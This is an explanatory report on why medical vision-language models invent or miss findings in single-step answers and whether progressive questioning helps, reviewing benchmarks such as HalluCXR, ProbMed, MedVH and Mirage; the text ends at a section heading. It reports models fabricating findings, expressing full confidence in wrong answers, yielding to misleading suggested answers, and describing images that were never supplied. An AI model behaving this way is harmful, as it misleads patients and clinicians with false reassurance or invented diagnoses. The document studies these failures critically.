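# Why single-step answers from medical vision-language models invent or miss findings, and whether progressive questioning helps

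## How a medical vision-language model answers a question about an image

A medical vision-language model is a program that takes a medical image and text as input and answers in text. The image may be a chest X-ray, a slice of a CT scan, a photograph of a skin lesion or a stained tissue slide. The text is usually a question or an instruction, such as a request for a radiology report. Some are general-purpose systems, such as Google's Gemini, that also accept medical images, while others have had further training on medical images and reports. Researchers mostly test these models with visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image.

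Medical vision-language models sometimes describe abnormalities that are not in the image or miss real ones. Both errors can happen when a user asks one broad question and accepts the first answer. One proposed remedy is to ask the model a series of narrower questions before it gives a conclusion. Whether this can work depends partly on how the model turns an image into text.

### From pixels to words

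Most designs combine a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that "directly observes the image". The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector), and combines information across the vectors over many layers. The projection layer, often a small neural network, converts the resulting vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on automated radiology report writing, likens these tokens to "visual words". The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens in one sequence, usually with the image first.

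MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google, follows the architecture of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 and takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, according to Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Gemma 3 divides an image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and pools these 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore stands for 16 patches, an area of 56 by 56 pixels, which on a chest X-ray 43 centimetres wide is a square with sides of about 27 millimetres. Each token is a vector that can hold a good deal of detail about its square, but the language model gets all its information about the image from these 256 vectors.

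The evidence is mixed on how much fine detail survives this process. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) warns that the fixed input size can lead to "small objects disappearing", and offers a workaround that crops the image and encodes each crop at full size. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of deleting visual tokens in general-purpose models. With its best method on one model, raising the deletion rate from 40% to 80% cut the score for reading documents from 78.4 to 57.5, but the score for detecting whether an object is present fell only from 84.7 to 84.0. Detecting a faint line on an X-ray is probably more like reading small print than detecting a chair in a living room. However, Google's team found that many medical vision tasks worked reasonably well at 448 by 448 pixels, half the resolution in each direction. *Gemma 4 Technical Report*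 (2026) describes a newer model with an adjustable cap of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens.

MedGemma 1.5 encodes a CT or MRI study slice by slice, and *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports a limit of 85 slices, or 21,760 visual tokens. The software takes 85 evenly spaced slices from a larger study and drops the rest. It takes 126 squares of tissue at random from a large pathology slide. If a lesion lies only in the part left out, no question can help the model see it.

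The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the question and whatever it has already written; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question, visual tokens) = P(token 1 | question, visual tokens) × P(token 2 | question, visual tokens, token 1) × …

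### One request, one answer

To give a single-step answer, the model samples from P(answer | question, visual tokens) in reply to one request, without intermediate questions or written reasoning. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this direct answering in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* and prompt for it with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is how Google tested MedGemma 1.5. At temperature one it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model, asked whether a lung has collapsed, gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3. At temperature zero the user reads "no" every time and can't see that "yes" had a probability of 0.3. At temperature one, about three replies in ten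 are "yes". *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* uses this variation by sampling 15 answers to each radiology question at temperature one and filtering out the questions on which the answers differ too much in meaning.

An answer is "single-step" if it responds to a single request, however long it is. A model asked for a full chest X-ray report may write three hundred words on the heart, the lungs and the ribs, but it hasn't been asked about any of these separately, so its own probabilities determine what the report includes. Each sentence also becomes context for the next, so an early "the lungs are clear" can make a later mention of a lung lesion less likely.

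Suppose an upright chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The air forms a rim one centimetre wide above the right lung, and a hairline marks the lung's edge. At MedGemma's resolution, the rim would be about 21 pixels wide, less than half the width of the square that one visual token covers. When a user asks, "Is anything wrong in this image?", the model misses the pneumothorax and replies, "No acute abnormality."

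That phrase is common in radiology reports and true of many chest X-rays, so a model could produce it while making little use of this particular image. Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the relevant part of the image. The language prior is the answer the model would expect from its training text and the wording of the question alone. When grounding is weak, for any of several suspected reasons, the model relies on the prior instead.

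### Fabricated findings, missed findings and false reassurance

A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image or established medical knowledge does not support. The kind that gets the most attention is the fabricated finding, an abnormality in the answer that does not appear in the image. A missed finding is an abnormality in the image that the answer leaves out. False reassurance is a statement that an image is normal or harmless when it contains an important finding.

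If an image shows a pneumothorax, the answer "No acute abnormality" both misses it and gives false reassurance. These errors can also occur separately. A report that correctly describes the heart and ribs but doesn't mention the pneumothorax has missed it without saying anything false. A model gives false reassurance without missing a finding when it reports a cancerous lung nodule but calls it benign.

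Counting false statements is a poor way to measure silent omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to count. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) grades each sentence of a generated report by clinical severity. A lesion invented on a normal image scores 0, a wrong type of disease 0.2, a wrong size or location 0.4, an error induced by a misleading prompt 0.6, a minor slip about the type of scan 0.8, and a correct sentence 1. The report's score is the mean over its sentences. The 0.2 grade includes "omissions", but an omission affects the mean only if an annotator assigns it to a sentence in the report. Otherwise, four true sentences that never mention the pneumothorax would score 1. Adding trivial sentences can also raise the score. Three true sentences and one invented lesion average 0.75, and four more true but trivial sentences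 raise the average to 0.875.

To catch an omission, someone has to determine what the image shows without relying on the model's reply. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires the same information. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases the model correctly flags, and specificity is the share of normal cases it correctly clears. The table gives hypothetical results for 1,000 chest X-rays.

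| | Pneumothorax present | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a pneumothorax | 60 | 45 |
| Model reports none | 40 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity here is 60/100, or 60%, and specificity is 855/900, or 95%. The model missed 40 findings and fabricated 45. Because most of the images are normal, those 45 make up 43% of its "yes" answers, even with 95% specificity. Overall accuracy is 91.5%, but a program that always answered "no" would reach 90% with a sensitivity of zero.

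### Steps the model writes and steps somebody sets

There are two common ways to add steps between the question and the conclusion. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, all in one reply. Wu and colleagues prompt this with "Please reason step by step" and divide the response into two stages, in which the model first describes the image in words and then reasons from that description together with the original input. In progressive questioning, the model answers an ordered series of narrower questions supplied from outside the model. Depending on the published method, a person writes the questions, a program takes them from a fixed list, or a second model composes them as it goes.

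A model that writes its own chain of reasoning chooses what to cover, so for the hypothetical X-ray it may discuss the heart at length and never reach the edge of the lung. A questioner can make sure the edge is covered by asking about it directly. For that image, a progressive series of questions might run as follows.

| Step | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image type | What kind of image is this? | A frontal chest X-ray |
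| Region | Are the tops of both lungs in view? | Yes |
| Lung edge | Do the lung markings reach the chest wall everywhere? | No; above the right lung there is a thin line with no markings beyond it |
| Size | How wide is the gap at its widest point? | About one centimetre |
| Diagnosis | What is the most likely explanation? | A small right-sided pneumothorax |

The order roughly follows *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that moves from image quality and basic information through anatomy and lesions to diagnosis. Clinicians' own questions progress similarly. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) notes that a junior trainee may ask whether a pneumothorax is present, while a senior one asks how big it is, since size affects decisions about invasive treatment.

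The third question helps most because the model cannot answer it without making a claim about the feature, which it could leave out when answering the broad question. That claim may still be wrong. A question's wording can also cause errors. "How large is the pneumothorax?" presupposes that there is one, so asking it about a healthy X-ray can lead the model to invent a finding.

Extra questions also lower specificity. Suppose a checklist covers five abnormalities, and the model correctly rules out each one in 95% of healthy images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a healthy image is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A gain in sensitivity from progressive questioning therefore means little without the false-alarm rate for the same questions on healthy images.

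There are three ways to give the model the sub-questions, and Zhou and colleagues compare them on the same 487 images. V denotes the visual tokens, and q₁ to q₅ and a₁ to a₅ denote the five questions and answers.

In independent questioning, the model answers each question separately, without its other answers as input. It samples the size estimate from P(a₄ | q₄, V), so its answer about the lung edge cannot affect the estimate, whether that answer is right or wrong. The model may also contradict itself from one question to the next.

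Joint questioning puts all five questions in one prompt, and the model answers them in one reply, sampled from P(a₁, …, a₅ | q₁, …, q₅, V). The model's first answer can therefore be influenced by the later questions. For example, a question about the width of a gap implies that there may be a gap.

Multi-turn questioning asks the questions in order and includes the earlier questions and answers in the input for each new one, so the size estimate comes from P(a₄ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, q₃, a₃, q₄, V). Of the three approaches, this is the closest to what most people mean by leading a model step by step. If the model gets the lung edge wrong and says that the markings reach the chest wall, that error becomes part of the evidence for its remaining answers.

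### The common test sets

Five datasets of images and questions recur throughout the research. In all of them, the model gets one question at a time and is expected to give a short answer. A good score therefore mostly reflects how well a model answers questions someone else has chosen, and doesn't show whether it would have mentioned a finding unprompted.

VQA-RAD (Lau and colleagues) has 3,515 questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 radiology images. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) has 14,028 questions in English and Chinese about 642 radiology images, on which physicians have outlined organs and diseases. *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) has 32,799 questions, about half of them yes/no, generated from the captions of 4,998 pathology images in textbooks and an online library. *PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has 227,000 question-answer pairs on 149,000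 images taken from papers in the PubMed Central archive. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns the labels of 73 existing datasets into 127,995 multiple-choice questions on 118,010 images of 12 types.

In the original split of VQA-RAD, some images appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can be tested on images it was trained on. Google's MedGemma team therefore used a different split, as did *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026). Scores from the two splits are not comparable. The MedGemma team also dropped PathVQA from its training data because of possible quality problems.

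## Benchmark studies of invented and missed findings

Several research groups have built benchmarks that count invented and missed findings directly, which VQA-RAD and the other common test sets don't do. The reported error rates are high, often above half of all answers, but depend heavily on how researchers phrase the request and what they count as an error.

### Three requests about the same X-ray

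*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 frontal chest X-rays from 220 patients. In three separate requests per X-ray, each model had to describe all visible findings, answer yes or no to whether one named finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 answers.

Wang and Li checked the answers for 12 types of abnormality against labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' original reports. A keyword program that recognises negations such as "no evidence of" identified the abnormalities each answer asserted. Wang and Li count both fabricated and omitted abnormalities as hallucinations, so their "hallucination rate" is the share of answers with at least one of either. It ranged from 61.9% to 82.3% across the six models.

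The table's three middle columns show that share for each request. The last two show the number of individual errors per 100 answers, calculated from the published totals across all three requests.

| Model | Describe all findings | Is finding X present? | Differential diagnosis | Fabrications per 100 answers | Omissions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 70 | 110 |
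| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 239 | 41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 157 | 51 |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 168 | 102 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 111 | 112 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 134 | 111 |

BiomedCLIP compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports those that match well enough, whereas the other models write text. BiomedCLIP fabricated the least. Gemini 3 Flash named far more abnormalities than the X-rays contained, so it missed few of the real ones.

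Models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. Across all models, the findings most often invented were lung opacity (29.6%), fluid around the lungs (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). The models missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces, but those two figures are based on only 18 and 21 images, respectively.

The error counts in the last two columns are less reliable than the percentages. For every model except GPT-5.1, they come from a second grading system, an AI judge based on Gemini. On a sample that two of the researchers also graded by hand, the judge flagged 171 of the 172 faulty answers, but also 34 of the 38 clean ones. It also seems to have penalised models for omitting things nobody asked about. It recorded 3,511 omissions in answers to the yes/no questions, more than the models could have made on the named findings alone, since two of them almost always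 answered yes. The study's figure of up to 80.2% of a model's answers containing a clinically dangerous error comes from the same judge and is probably too high. The keyword program agreed much better with the human graders, with 97.6% of its flags correct.

Error rates fell by 18 to 75 percentage points when Wang and Li switched from open description to the yes/no question, and they recommend such questions as an easy first defence. The drop is weak evidence for progressive questioning, because an open description can go wrong on any of 12 abnormalities and a yes/no answer on only one. If a model were wrong about each abnormality 20% of the time, independently, it would make at least one error in 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, of its descriptions. Switching to the yes/no question would then cut its error rate from 93% to 20%, even with no change in its accuracy on each abnormality. For a fair comparison,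 the model should be asked about all 12 abnormalities one by one, and the errors counted over the whole set.

### Questions whose answer is usually yes

The correct answer was yes for 79% of the yes/no questions in HalluCXR. A model that always answered yes would therefore have an error rate of about 21% without looking at the image. The two lowest error rates on these questions were 20.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 20.9% for LLaVA-NeXT.

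Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for the uneven split, so a model that gives the same answer to every question scores 50%.

| Model | Error rate, with 79% "yes" answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 74.2% |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 50.0% |

The ranking nearly reverses when models are judged on how well they distinguish findings that are present from those that are absent. GPT-5.1, which had looked worse than Gemini 3 Flash, was much better at this. Qwen2-VL, by contrast, usually answered no, with a sensitivity of 20.8% and a specificity of 88.8%. Its 65% error rate is mostly due to this bias, because the correct answer on this test was usually yes. In a clinic where one X-ray in ten showed the finding, a model that always answered yes would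 be wrong nine times in ten.

The split also limits what the study can establish about specificity. Only about 180 of the 856 questions have the answer no, and 153 of the X-rays are normal. A normal X-ray can only be used for a question whose answer is no, so nearly all the evidence about false alarms on yes/no questions comes from normal images. The study provides very little evidence on whether a model that correctly identifies an enlarged heart will also answer yes when asked about a pneumothorax that isn't there.

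On the normal X-rays, every error the keyword program found is a fabrication, because there are no abnormalities to omit. Across the three requests, Gemini 3 Flash fabricated findings in 89.1% of its answers, InternVL2 in 70.8%, LLaVA-NeXT in 69.3%, GPT-5.1 in 54.0%, Qwen2-VL in 43.4% and BiomedCLIP in 7.6%. Some of these fabrications come from the wording of the requests. Asking for a differential diagnosis implies that something is wrong, as Wang and Li acknowledge, and the yes/no question names an abnormality. Qwen2-VL did relatively well on normal X-rays, but it made an error in 95.0% of its answers about X-rays with exactly one abnormality.

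### Confidence, answer length and voting

Wang and Li told the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained an error. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest of the five models they could assess. Users who relied on stated confidence would often trust wrong answers, at least from Qwen2-VL and GPT-5.1.

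Answer length looked like a better warning sign, but much of the difference in length came from the type of request. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without errors averaged 402. When one faulty and one clean answer were picked at random, the faulty one was longer 78% of the time. Yes/no questions contribute to this gap because they get short answers and offer few chances for error. Among open descriptions alone, the faulty answer was longer 64.5% of the time. Among yes/no answers, it was longer 44.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

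The main remedy Wang and Li tested was voting, which accepted a finding only if enough of the six models reported it. This mostly traded one type of error for the other. Accepting anything that at least one model reported gave a fabrication rate of 32.9% and an omission rate of 12.4%. Requiring three models cut fabrications to 5.4% but raised omissions to 53.0%. Giving better-calibrated models more weight produced intermediate rates of 9.9% and 35.8%. The 84.8% reduction in fabrication claimed in the abstract compares the best voting rule with the pool in which a single vote was enough, a much weaker baseline than any one good model.

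### Pairing a true question with a false one

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a benchmark that deals more directly with the bias towards yes. It has 57,132 yes/no questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. ProbMed pairs each question whose answer is yes with one about something absent from the image, whose answer is no. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

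One image in the set is a brain CT scan with a growing mass in the right temporal lobe. To get one pair of questions right, a model has to answer yes when asked if the scan shows a mass and no when asked if it shows calcification of the brain's surface and its lining. In a second pair, the correct answers are yes to the mass being in the right temporal lobe and no to it being in the right thalamus. A model that always answers yes gets half the questions right but none of the pairs.

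Across the 12 models, accuracy on pairs was on average 27.78 percentage points lower than accuracy on individual questions. Some drop is expected because both answers in a pair must be right. GPT-4o got 76.31% of individual questions right and 55.60% of pairs, close to the 58% or so it would have scored on pairs if its errors were independent. LLaVA-v1, an early open model, got 55.82% of individual questions right but only 19.30% of pairs. Independent errors would have given it about 31%, so its errors must often have come from giving the same answer to both questions.

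The questions also form a series, starting with the type of scan and the organ, then asking whether anything is abnormal, what the finding is and where it is. Zhou and colleagues' DrVD-Bench follows a similar order. The table gives accuracy at each stage for the three strongest models.

| Stage | Random guessing | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 25.00% | 92.51% | 97.03% | 96.47% |
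| Organ | 25.00% | 71.73% | 68.13% | 75.69% |
| Any abnormality | 50.00% | 53.30% | 61.79% | 60.29% |
| Which finding | 35.67% | 35.19% | 29.30% | 27.93% |
| Where it is | 36.48% | 22.40% | 24.06% | 18.44% |

The paper's title refers to the last two rows. Scoring below chance doesn't mean that the models know less than a coin. A coin flip gets both questions of a pair right a quarter of the time, whereas a model with a fixed habit of agreeing never does. LLaVA-v1 got 0.35% of the finding pairs right. (The random baselines for the last two stages are above 25%, presumably because some healthy images have only the question about an absent finding.)

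Yan and colleagues then looked at each stage using only the images on which a model had passed the earlier ones. Even after GPT-4V had correctly identified the scan, the organ and the presence of an abnormality, it got only 36.90% of the finding pairs right. In about half of its failures it denied the real finding, and in 42% it accepted the false one. At the location stage, Gemini Pro accepted a false location in 77% of its failures. Yan and colleagues applied the order of the stages only in this analysis. The models didn't receive their earlier answers as context, so ProbMed can show where accuracy falls but not whether asking in order would raise it. Two other benchmarks, ClinHallu and Med-StepBench, are designed to locate the step at which an error begins.

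In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Yan and colleagues had six models describe the image first and then use the description to answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.51 points. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-v1.5, improved from 40.19% to 54.55%, but GPT-4o dropped by 3.55 points. When the open models received descriptions written by GPT-4o, they gained an average of 9.44 points, which suggests that misreading the image caused a large share of their errors.

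### Wrong images and wrong suggestions

ProbMed asks its false questions about the right image. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on chest X-ray tasks in which the request was faulty. In one task, they replaced the X-ray with an unrelated picture, such as a retinal photograph or an X-ray of another body part, and added the option "This is not a suitable question for the image." GPT-4V chose this option 97.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, and 1.4% for the general-purpose LLaVA. The others usually answered the question as though the image were the right X-ray.

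When the question assumed a feature that the X-ray did not show, GPT-4V spotted the mistake in 35.6% of cases and CheXagent in 18.2%. No other model reached 5%. Progressive questioning runs the same risk if it asks about the size of a finding before establishing that the finding is present.

Gu and colleagues also suggested correct or wrong answers to the models and asked them to explain why each answer was right or wrong. CheXagent rejected 96.4% of the wrong suggestions, but also 76.8% of the correct ones. GPT-4V rejected 74.6% of the wrong suggestions and 53.4% of the correct ones. LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, rejected correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. CheXagent answered 46.2% of these questions correctly with no suggestion, but after a wrong suggestion it gave the correct alternative only 9.4% of the time.

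The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that medical models hallucinate more than general ones. GPT-4V did hallucinate less than the medical models on faulty requests, but it was also probably much larger than the other models. In report writing, 46.1% of the diseases named by CheXagent, a medical model, were absent from the X-ray, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4V and 76.0% for LLaVA. CheXagent was also slightly better than GPT-4V at denying absent abnormalities, though it did so only 37.8% of the time.

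Two simple changes helped. Most models did better with a hint that the suggested answer might be wrong. The other change was to have a general model break a misleading question into simpler ones for a chest X-ray model, then combine the replies. Together, the two models beat the best single model.

### What open and yes/no questions can detect

Only an open request shows whether a model would mention a pneumothorax without being asked about it, which is what matters to someone who uploads a scan and asks what is wrong. But open requests also invite speculation, and graders have to interpret free text. A yes/no question is easy to grade and, if the correct answer is often enough no, shows whether the model tends to agree with what the question suggests. However, it also indicates where to look.

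Models can also be biased towards answering no. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models about pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on 864 chest X-rays, half of which showed one. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered no every time, missing all 432 cases, and wrote fluent explanations that listed the signs of pneumothorax as absent. On the same images, MedGemma detected 38% of cases and Lingshu 67%. An average over many findings would hide this failure, because a model can fail completely on one finding and do reasonably well on the rest. The two failing models did carry some information about pneumothorax, since a simple classifier trained on their internal activations could detect it.

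MedGemma 1.5 shows a similar gap between what a model can distinguish and what it answers. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), it was the best of five models at ranking brain MRI scans by how much patient movement had blurred them. Yet when it had to choose a category, it called 92.7% of the scans "severe".

Neither format measures harm to patients. Some researchers instead grade errors by severity, a practice that goes back to Med-HallMark, a 2024 benchmark that *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* presents as the first for medical images. HalluCXR also grades severity, on three levels, the highest being "wrong treatment or missed finding". These grades reflect judgements about what could happen if a doctor believed the sentence. An invented pneumothorax would get the same grade whether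 the reader was a radiologist who might notice the error in seconds or a patient at home who might not.

### Results for models of late 2026

The strongest models in HalluCXR are about a year old, and those in ProbMed and MedVH date from 2024 or earlier. *Sage-Med* (2026), a November report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers much newer models, including GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. It introduces the laboratory's own medical model and compares 68 models that accept images. These models averaged 68.93% on text-only medical tests and 44.59% on tests of image understanding. Within a model family, larger models improved mainly on the text tests.

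The best models have improved unevenly. On a test that requires drawing a box around the right structure or abnormality, one version of GPT-6.2 scored 64.25%, while the average for all models was 5.56%. ProbMed found that the best models do worse than chance at locating abnormalities. Its location questions are a different and in some ways easier task, but that finding is unlikely to hold for GPT-6.2. On 15 tests that each cover a single type of scan or body region, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 52.95%, slightly below the older GPT-5.4, at 54.27%.

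Basic perception has improved too. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two brain scans of the same person lined up. Without any examples, GPT-6 Astra judged 91.3% of MRI pairs correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 76.3%, and MedGemma 1.5 50%. With one aligned and one misaligned pair as examples, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose to 96.3%. This is a useful test of perception, but it doesn't involve finding disease.

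In the Shanghai laboratory's comparison, letting a model reason before it answered made little difference to image reading. Reasoning models averaged 48.09% over 22 tests of perception, and the others averaged 47.55%. The two groups contain different models, so four pairs of Qwen3-VL models of the same size and base provide better evidence. In each pair, the reasoning version did better on medical knowledge but worse on general and specialised image understanding.

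Radiologists still outperform models on hard cases, though by less than in 2025. That September, every major model scored below radiology trainees on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. Two months later, Singh (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees' 45% but well below the 83% of qualified radiologists. The laboratory has since released a 200-case version that takes confidence into account and allows "I don't know" as an answer. On that version, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident*.

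These studies mostly report accuracy, and none gives separate fabrication and omission rates that could replace HalluCXR's. HalluCXR's rates are still useful evidence about GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but weak evidence about GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. The closest thing to an update on missed findings comes from Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*. They gave 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, to seven consumer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 (21%) passed. The researchers chose cases they expected the models to fail, and they warn against treating the failure rate as typical of everyday use. No physicians attempted the same cases for comparison.

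The kinds of error are more informative than the error rate. Systems often found one abnormality, reported it confidently and stopped. Only two of the seven systems identified both fractures on one X-ray, and all seven missed the same hidden second fracture on a hip X-ray. In another case, systems invented a fracture and an operation to repair it, and overlooked a metal implant that was there. No system expressed doubt on any case it failed. Question format also affected the results. For six patients, the researchers asked both an open question and a multiple-choice one, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one and failed the other. Four systems picked the right option for a patient with several leg injuries, but only two gave an acceptable answer to the open question. The surgeon noted that the list of options had helped the systems towards the diagnosis.

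## Why a single-step answer can ignore the image

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for answers that don't fit the image. The model may follow its language prior. Training on images paired with finished reports may not have taught it the observations that lead to a conclusion. The encoder may lose a small lesion when it compresses the image. The language model may also give too much weight to the wrong words or part of the image. Any of these could make a model answer "No acute abnormality" to an X-ray with a small pneumothorax, but extra questions can't fix all of them.

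### A weak cue and a strong prior

Suppose 5% of the X-rays at a clinic show a certain finding. A model picks up only a vague visual cue, such as a slight difference in brightness, which is four times likelier when the finding is present. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the cue are the odds before it multiplied by four:

odds before = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds after = 0.053 × 4 ≈ 0.21

probability = 0.21 / 1.21 ≈ 17%

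"Normal" is still the most likely answer, at 83%, and a model with these probabilities would give it every time at temperature zero. If a closer look reveals a cue that is 30 times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent, the odds of the finding rise to about 1.6 and its probability to 61%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 X-rays, with cue rates chosen to give those two ratios.

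| | Cue appears, finding present (of 50) | Cue appears, finding absent (of 950) | Chance of the finding when the cue appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague cue | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Cue from a close look | 45 | about 29 | 61% |

A single-step answer can therefore be falsely reassuring even when it is a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence. A radiologist who put the chance of a pneumothorax at 17% would look again, but a single-step answer gives only the most likely conclusion.

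This model is simplified. A neural network may not follow Bayes' rule, and the prior it learned from training text may not match the clinic's patients. The wording of the question can also shift the prior. Real images have many possible findings, which compete with each other.

For progressive questioning, the most important omission is that cues from one image are rarely independent. Three independent cues, each four times as likely when the finding is present, would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 77%. If the model bases all three answers on the same faint patch, the odds should only quadruple and the probability should stay at 17%, so a model that counts the answers as separate evidence will be far too confident.

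### Answers without an image

Withholding the image is one way to measure the language prior. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 medical and non-medical categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts commonly do, most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist, GPT-5 described clear lungs and concluded, "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected."

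The prior can also produce fabricated findings. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any images. In the prompt, they told the model that there was one attachment. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were much more common in total. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease.

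The same team ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That figure overstates how much the models can infer from the text, because they would get some answers right by guessing. The VQA-RAD test in this experiment had only yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images could guess at random without them and still score about 50%, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

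Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions. With five options per question, three models guessing independently would eliminate 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) by chance. The remaining questions were also all ones that GPT-5.1 had already answered incorrectly without the image.

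Their strongest evidence comes from a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on 100,000 question-answer pairs from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied the benchmark's answer patterns, so the comparison is a poor measure of their skill, but the result shows that a model can learn to do very well on such questions without using an image.

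Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that a text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on 452 questions about findings that were all present, because it answered yes to nearly everything. On a larger set that also included absent findings, its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, no better than chance.

The results of blank-image tests depend on the model and the instructions. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% and that of three other models by less than 10%. The questions came with a written case description, which may often have been enough to answer them. Wu and colleagues included a blank-image test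 in their comparison of direct and step-by-step answers.

Newer models can do much better. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When 183 images were replaced with plain grey, no model reported the finding, and all nine returned a request for a better image. The prompt offered that option, and a grey image is not a missing one, so the result doesn't directly contradict *Mirage*. But a model that detects a blank image may still rely heavily on its prior when the image is real.

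### Removing only the evidence

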